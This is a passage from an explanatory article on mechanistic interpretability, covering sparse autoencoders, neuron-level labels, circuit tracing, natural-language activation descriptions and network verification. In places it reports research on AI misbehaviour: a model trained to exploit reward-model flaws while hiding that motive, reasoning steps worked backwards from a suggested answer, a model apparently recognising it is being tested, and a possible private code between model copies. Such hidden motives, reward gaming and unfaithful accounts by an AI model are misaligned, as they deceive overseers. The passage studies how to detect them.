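which is the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty for using features. The penalty pushes most of the numbers in f to 0, so that a few active features account for each input. (Later versions often limit the number of active features in other ways.) For the three features on a plane, the ideal dictionary would have three entries. Given the activations (−0.5, 0.87), it would return 0, 1, 0, which a person can read as "B". Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features are, so a person or another model has to name each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

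In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoders only on text. The features also affected the model's output. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge.

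The faults became clear over the next two years. The most basic is reconstruction error. When A and B are both active, the simple readout in the table returns 0.5, 0.5, 0, and rebuilding from those numbers gives (0.25, 0.43), half the true activations. Autoencoders for real models also leave a remainder, which is as unreadable as the original activations and which the model may be using.

With more entries in the autoencoder's dictionary, a feature for dogs may split into features for poodles and terriers, and nothing in the method determines where this should stop. One feature can also absorb another. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1. For the word "snake", using both features adds 2λ to the penalty. A single feature that points halfway between them adds only 1.41λ, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two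 of its sides. The penalty is therefore lower if the "snake" feature includes the initial letter, but the "starts with S" feature then stays at 0 for a word it should detect.

Some structures may not suit a dictionary of directions. If a model arranged the days of the week in a ring, no single direction would capture the ring. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* found that each feature of an autoencoder captures only part of such a curve.

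By 2025, according to the newsletter Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers were disappointed with these dictionaries. Teams that made dictionaries for the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text unrelated to religion. For practical jobs such as lie detection, the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods such as linear probes. To make a probe for cats, a researcher collects the model's activations for texts that are and aren't about cats, and finds the direction that best separates them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that methods trained on labelled examples often beat sparse autoencoders. But a probe finds only what somebody thought to look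 for, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about unexpected behaviour.

### About 200 neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues returned to studying neurons and asked how many a model needs to choose between singular and plural verbs. For instance, it should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the model's preference, m, by subtracting the score for the wrong verb from the score for the right one.

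A circuit is a small part of the network that is supposed to do such a job. To test one, the researchers replace every activation outside it with that neuron's average over many sentences, so that only the circuit still carries information about the sentence in question. Let m(M) be the average preference of the whole model, m(C) its preference when only the circuit C works normally, m(C̄) its preference when everything except the circuit does, and m(∅) its preference when every activation has been averaged. Then

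faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose that m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything averaged, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.4 with only the rest working. The circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9, and its completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Both measures are necessary because a network may do the same job twice. If two separate groups of neurons could each pick the right verb alone, either group would have a faithfulness of 1, and we could tell that it wasn't the whole mechanism only because its completeness would also be 1.

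In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 neurons, around 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron once for each word at which it mattered. A circuit made of sparse autoencoder features needs about as few parts, but it also requires a second network, which leaves an unexplained remainder.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders for two reasons. First, researchers had usually taken the output of a whole block of neurons, after its weights had mixed their activations together. The individual numbers in that output have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, someone could rotate the list and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's behaviour. The same rotation doesn't work on the neurons' own activations, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Using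 those activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second reason was the method for deciding which neurons matter, which Arora and colleagues improved. They multiplied the difference in a neuron's activation between two matched sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by the slope of m with respect to that activation. To make the slopes less noisy, they treated the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for the sentence in question.

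They then studied a task that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced with learned features, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carried out the step from the city to the state, and changing them changed the answer. This does not prove that each neuron has a meaning a person could put into words, because a circuit of 200 neurons can be small, faithful and complete and still consist of neurons like 4e:55.

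### Looking at the cat and car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons that appear polysemantic have a single job that observers failed to recognise. His example is a neuron that seems to detect both cats and cars. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of opening a familiar grid of images and wondering for a few seconds what one thing the neuron might be detecting. He concluded that it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, but not to a dobermann or a snail. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that, after criticism, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron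 does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

Any two objects have some property in common, so the label "V shape" would mean little if it explained only cats and cars. It also covers pool tables and excludes the dobermann, which supports the label, although Cammarata chose these examples himself.

His general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to respond to new things that are related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, though the grouping looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the finished neuron. If superposition were responsible, a network would instead group unrelated things because they rarely occur together.

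These two explanations predict different things about small networks. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated features in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, but found that the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. He also updated the design with later improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the size or the training data. In the last layer, where he had once found almost nothing readable, he now considers 99% to 100% of the neurons easy to interpret. He concludes that the old layer was unreadable because it had learned badly, not because it had too few neurons. This is the best evidence in the essay, but he judged for himself which neurons were readable.

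A neuron in a language model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so Cammarata counts its two sides separately and calls them "poles". In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some of the apparent exceptions came from faults in the tools. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have an unrelated second function because the tool analyzed only the preceding words, until the researchers noticed that the neuron was responding just before the word "boat".

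### What a neuron adds

A neuron can be described by its effects instead of by what activates it. In a transformer, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the list that the layers pass along. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to read these contributions as words. One neuron in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The two topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

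In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also answered two other old objections to treating neurons as the units of computation. When they moved a neuron's output to another layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, though researchers had thought that the same numbers might mean different things in different layers. And while making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

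This last finding supports one part of the old idea of distributed representation, that one piece of knowledge involves many neurons. The other part, that each neuron serves many unrelated concepts, now looks wrong for most neurons, at least when researchers judge them by what they add.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the list of numbers that passes between layers but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise and partly because compression is more necessary in the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has only 4,096 numbers for each token, while each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons that read from it and write to it. If Linsefors is right, researchers could study single neurons to learn what a model does at each step, but would still need something like a dictionary, or the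 tensor products that McCoy and colleagues fitted, to learn what information passes between layers.

A mixture can also be non-random without being recognisable to a person. If networks packed features arbitrarily, two networks trained separately should pack them differently. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that polysemantic structures carry over between language models with different designs and training. This agrees with Cammarata's view that there are reasons for the groupings. But Gong and colleagues describe the associations as not yet fully intelligible, so a stable grouping may not be readable.

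### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 a project at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in a language model. News reports compared this figure with the new 90%, which made progress look faster than it was. As Mowshowitz says in thezvi, the two figures aren't comparable.

| Network | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, OpenAI, 2023 | A written description predicts the neuron's activations well | 1.7% of neurons |
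| GPT-2 XL, Cammarata, 2026 | The neuron has just one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, 2026 | The pole has one main job, with or without offshoots | About 90% of poles |

Cammarata's audit differs from the 2023 study in its model, unit and standard. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and larger models probably have more specialised neurons. A neuron whose positive side responds to insects and whose negative side responds to taxes is mixed when counted as one unit, but each side is clean when counted separately. In 2023, one language model wrote a description of each neuron, which was then tested by simulating the neuron's activations from that description alone. Cammarata's audit instead assessed whether the activations belong together. He says the exact share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one considers a single thing.

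The 70% figure, from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, at least holds the model constant. With a random sample of 500, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between 70% and 1.7%. Better tools and a more lenient standard can, and nobody has yet separated their effects. An older result shows how much the standard matters. In 2022, a year before OpenAI reported its 1.7%, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models, and for 60% after a change to the nonlinear function, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

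Nanda thinks the new standard is too lenient. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, was harsher and considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

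Cammarata's group answered part of this in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied the neurons of another Qwen model and had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. They then tested the descriptions by using them to make predictions, which is much closer to the standard of 2023.

- Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
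- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then supplied activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
- The agents could write texts that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because a passage about Colorado differs from most other passages in many ways. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% is more impressive because it depends on getting the activations right token by token. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

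### What the labels leave out

Nanda's other objection, which applies even if every label is correct, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it was active together with one for socks. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, so nobody will check the combinations one by one. XCON's rules posed the same difficulty, even though somebody could read each one.

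Tigges and colleagues tried to reduce the number of neurons that matter. In the parts of the model they were studying, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to 0 on each pass, and the model's prediction error on ordinary text rose by 2.9%. That suggests a person can ignore most of the network most of the time. But the 2.9% is an average, and a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million would hardly affect it, even if that behaviour depended entirely on weak activations.

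The saving also doesn't keep up with the size of the models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same pattern held in three other families, though the number rose only 1.4-fold in one of them. The study doesn't test whether those neurons have clear meanings. Even if they do, explaining a single token in the largest Gemma model would take about 286,000 clear statements, and a person would need some way to summarise them without losing the one that matters. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that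 people currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models.

Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to interpret. Their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, and each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. His strongest hope is that this might be most of what is needed for interpretability, though he admits this is highly speculative.

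A partial list of units is already useful for finding particular faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons chosen by their descriptions to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model. Simple supervised methods are therefore still better at detection, as they were when compared with sparse autoencoders, but neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training.

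### Networks with few connections

All of these methods try to interpret a finished network. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to be easier to read from the start. A neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to every number in the list that the layers pass along, so even a neuron with a clear meaning has thousands of connections to explain. After each training step, Gao's group kept only the largest weights and set the rest to 0, which left about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest networks.

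The circuits that remained were small enough to draw. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the network, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step later copies the answer to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

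For a network of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the whole network larger recovers some of the loss, but Gao's group could not keep the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and today's assistants have many billions. Sparse networks also take far more computation to train than equally capable ordinary ones, because the chips used for training are built to multiply full tables of numbers. Rudin thinks the law should require a readable model wherever one performs as well as a black box, but sparse networks don't yet come close to performing as well as ordinary general-purpose language models.

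## How far an explanation of a network can be trusted

Knowing what single neurons respond to doesn't explain why a network gave a particular answer. Explaining the answer requires describing how the parts work together and showing that the description is true. The description should fit the behaviour in question, leave little out, and correctly predict both what the network does with new inputs and what happens when a part of it is changed.

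Suppose someone claims that network B, from the two-input example, counts the 1s as network A does. The claim fits network B's answers for the four original inputs but not for others, such as (2, 0). It also fails when someone switches off the second hidden neuron. If that neuron cancelled the count, switching it off would change only the answer for (1, 1). Instead, the answer for (0, 1) changes from 1 to 0.

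Even intervention can leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms as explanations of their network for the same task: "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that might hold its intermediate results. They replaced those neurons' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, and there were 159 ways of matching them to its neurons. Fewer than 2% of the other small networks they tested had exactly one match.

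Different explanations of a network can predict the same outputs, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists can describe the same motion in Lagrange's terms or Hamilton's and make identical predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to control a network may be content with any explanation that predicts the effects of a change. An auditor who wants to know whether a model was trying to deceive someone needs more, because explanations that predict the same outputs may differ on that point.

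### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thorough attempts to explain a large model's individual answers. Anthropic's method works on one prompt at a time.

1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. Each feature reads the list of numbers at one layer and can add to the output of the neurons there and in every later layer.
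2. For the prompt they are studying, they add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the real neurons. They keep the model's attention patterns as they were.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects them.
4. They discard the features that hardly affect the answer, label the rest by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

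The result is a graph of what influenced what. The best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts when run without the corrections. The corrections make the outputs match exactly by putting back whatever the substitute missed, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. The substitute might still compute the answer differently from the original.

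Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute with 30 million features. Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that prepare the model to say a capital. These two groups together activate features for saying "Austin".

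Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" receives 1.5 from Texas, 0.8 from "say a capital", 0.2 directly from Dallas, and 0.3 from the corrections, for a total of 2.8. About a tenth of that comes from the corrections, which nobody can interpret, so the graph at least gives some idea of how much it leaves unexplained.

The researchers then tested the graph on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the explanation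 to fit the results.

This is good evidence that the model works out the state first and then the capital. But the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, as if the model partly remembered the pair, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Discarding minor features typically makes a graph ten times smaller but loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explains, and the smaller graph can still have tens of thousands of connections. The method also can't explain why attention moves information from one word to another. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step seems to have worked by changing which words attention took information from, so the graph didn't show it.

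### The model's own account of its arithmetic

Asking the model for an explanation is easier, but its answer may not describe how it got the result. When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answered "95", then explained that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. In the graph for the same sum, one group of features estimated the total at about 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, and nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

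The model's explanation fits its answer, but it describes the method taught in schools, which is a valid way to add, rather than the method the model used. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through whatever weight changes reduce its errors. Nothing in training makes the explanation match how the model adds.

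The researchers' explanation also did well on cases they hadn't designed it for. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to have added the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

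Reasoning that a model writes out before answering can be just as misleading. In one problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The prompt included a hint that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its steps, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the steps led to those instead. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Haiku wrote 8 regardless of the answer they suggested.

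Written steps can therefore be necessary for an answer, as they were in He and colleagues' experiments with deleted text, but still not accurately record how the model reached it. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need a way to check that reasoning against what happens inside the model.

### Translating activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method for explaining a model's activations in ordinary English without relying on the model's own account. The method trains two copies of the model under study. One copy, the describer, receives the activations at one layer for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the rebuilder, estimates the activations from this text alone. Both copies are first trained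 on summaries written by another Claude model, because otherwise the describer writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then favours descriptions that let the rebuilder estimate the activations more accurately.

The score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 in the practice stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished systems.

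The descriptions have led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

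A harder test used a version of Haiku that researchers had given a hidden motive. They trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in the systems that score AI models' answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that auditors with the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the descriptions, even when they had other interpretability tools.

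That is an improvement, but an auditor that misses a planted motive at least 85% of the time can't show that a model has none. Repeating the audit might help. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of finding the motive, ten attempts would find it at least once about 75% of the time, though somebody would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not the scoring systems that connected them.

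### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Some of the descriptions were wrong. One described a passage on Korean history as referring to a work called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, although reconstruction improved greatly.

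This can happen because training rewards text that helps the rebuilder, whether or not the text is true. If the real passage is about Korean kings, an invented quotation about a Korean king can still help because its subject is roughly right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, and deleting a false claim on the right subject harmed it more than deleting an irrelevant one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

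The two copies might also have developed a private code, in which certain phrases carried information that no human reader would notice. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code yet. Another problem is that the describer, itself a capable language model, could draw a sensible conclusion from the activations that the original model never drew. A reader would then mistake the describer's reasoning for the original model's.

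These doubts matter most for claims that nobody can check against the text. For 26% of the problems in a popular programming test, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. There is no independent record of what the model recognised, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and it rose when they altered the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested. These results support comparisons between sets of prompts, but they don't show that 26% is an accurate count.

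### Good scores from random networks

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by whether people or models can describe their features and whether the features can rebuild the activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested these measures on networks that had learned nothing about language. The researchers took language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks' activations. They had a language model describe the features, then tested whether a model given a description could tell which words in a text activated the feature.

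In many cases, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. This is probably because a random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds only to "snake", and the description "the word snake" will predict its activity almost perfectly. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, but the usual scores don't measure this difference.

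Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but randomised part of the autoencoder instead. For example, they fixed its feature directions at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from random starting points. These versions did nearly as well as normal ones:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
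|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a precise change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The word "partly" matters because the directions that could move were able to turn up to about 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning.

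Their other experiment avoids this difficulty because they knew the true features in advance. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover those features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features, and the true features it misses are likely to be rare.

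The features found in real models may still be meaningful. A random network couldn't have answered "Sacramento", and changes that alter a trained model's answer in a predicted way are much stronger evidence than a readable label. But a high score for labels means little until researchers know what a random network would score on the same test.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

An explanation is easier to understand if it involves few neurons, so researchers would like to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation finding such a circuit requires. They considered networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons, which transformers also contain. One of their problems is to decide, given a network, an input and a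 number u, whether some circuit of at most u neurons produces the same output on that input as the whole network.

Finding the smallest circuit, or subset of neurons, that explains a network's behavior has been proved to be an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but nobody knows a method for finding one that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every subset is impractical because a network of only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, under any of the definitions of "close" studied.

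Researchers would rather have a circuit that matches the network on every possible input. Finding one is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit may take too long when it could differ from the network on any input.

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. Trained networks might be easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they are not, since existing methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that fail on new inputs. They also proved that the single-input version of the problem can be converted into a standard logic problem, which programs can often solve well in practice.

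Researchers can also settle for a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without, though it may contain many useless ones. To find one, a program can remove neurons in a fixed order until the output changes. The circuit just before that change is quasi-minimal, because removing the next neuron changes the output. The program can find such a point faster by trying to remove half the neurons, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. For a network of 459,000 neurons, this takes about 19 tests.

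Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output, succeed because they solve problems of this easier kind. This would explain why researchers can use the resulting circuits to predict or change behaviour, even though the circuits contain unnecessary parts and vary with the methods' settings. Similarly, the circuit of 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for choosing a verb may not be the smallest, and its success on the sentences tested doesn't guarantee the same result on others.

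### What the unexplained part could do

Models often have several routes to the same behaviour, as in the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues found this even in the version of Haiku with the hidden motive, where they knew the motive in advance. The model tended to add a verse about the poem it had just written, and suppressing the features for flaws in scoring systems cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. Its recommendation of chocolate as a soup ingredient depended more on a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes than on those features. An auditor who had correctly identified the motive would still not have explained everything the model did.

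A rare behaviour can also arise from parts that people understand individually. Suppose a model is choosing between a safe line of code and a vulnerable one, and the safe line's score is ahead by 1.5. Eight neurons respond to ordinary things, such as a year, a file name or a polite tone, and each adds 0.2 to the vulnerable line's score. Any seven add only 1.4, so the model still writes the safe line, but all eight add 1.6 and it writes the vulnerable one. A researcher could label each neuron correctly and dismiss its contribution as too small to matter. Checking every combination isn't feasible, because a model with 459,000 neurons has about 5 × 10⁴⁰ groups of eight.

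Leaving the eight neurons out of an explanation would barely lower its score on ordinary measures of completeness. If they are active together in one prompt in a million, the explanation is still right on the other 999,999. A test on 1,000 random prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including one where it fails.

A researcher may not have to explain every neuron to rule out the vulnerability. It would be enough to know that the unexplained part of the network always adds less than 1.5 to the vulnerable line's score. Establishing this takes a proof that covers every prompt, because a rare combination hardly changes the average effect and so could be missed by measuring it.

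## What can be proved about a network's behaviour

A verification problem consists of a set of inputs, a network, and a requirement that the output must meet for every input in the set. For the model choosing between two lines of code, the inputs are all possible prompts, and the requirement is that the unexplained neurons together add less than 1.5 to the vulnerable line's score. A program called a verifier may prove that the requirement holds, find a counterexample (an input from the set that breaks it), or run out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof has to cover every input in the set.

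### Two neurons and a range of inputs

Network B, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose its inputs come from noisy sensors, so a 1 may arrive as anything from 0.9 to 1 and a 0 as anything from 0 to 0.1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

| Quantity | x1 from 0.9 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.1 | Both inputs from 0 to 1 |
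|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.8 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| x2 − x1 | −1 to −0.8 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The middle column proves that y is at least 0.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the noisy range. In the right-hand column, the upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose. The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it can't exceed 1. Interval arithmetic gives 2 because it assumes both neurons can be at their maximum together, which is impossible because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 are never both positive.

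If the requirement were that y stays below 1.5, this method couldn't prove it, even though it is true. Such verifiers are called "sound but incomplete", meaning that their proofs are correct but they don't always find one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best current verifiers are usually incomplete so that they can handle large networks. The bounds get looser as networks grow. If each of 459,000 neurons could add at most 0.001 to a score, interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 459 for their total, even if no prompt ever activated more than a few of them.

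Splitting the problem into two cases makes the bound tight here. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then x2 − x1 is 0 or less, so the second neuron is off and y is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the first neuron is off and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

### Why the cases multiply

One split was enough because both neurons depend on the same difference. In general, each neuron whose input could be positive or negative needs its own split, which can double the number of cases. Ten such neurons can give 1,024 cases, and 30 can give about a billion. Many of these cases are impossible, but the verifier has to determine which.

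Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the statement "A or B or not C" is false only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. The neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If a network has one such neuron for each statement on a list, and subtracts all their outputs from 1, the result is 1 only when every statement is true. (A few more neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) Checking whether the output can reach 1 therefore means checking whether all the statements can be true together. Computer scientists can convert every problem in NP into a list of this kind, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve all of those problems quickly.

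As with circuits, this is a worst-case result, so a verifier may still work well on the networks people build.

### Keeping track of where a range came from

A team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years. It avoids many splits by using bound propagation. For each neuron, it keeps upper and lower bounds that are linear functions of the neuron's inputs, rather than just a range of numbers.

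Take a neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1. The line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z) in that range. In network B, z is x1 − x2 for one neuron and the other neuron's input is −z, so

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

The z cancels, and the bound is the true maximum without any split.

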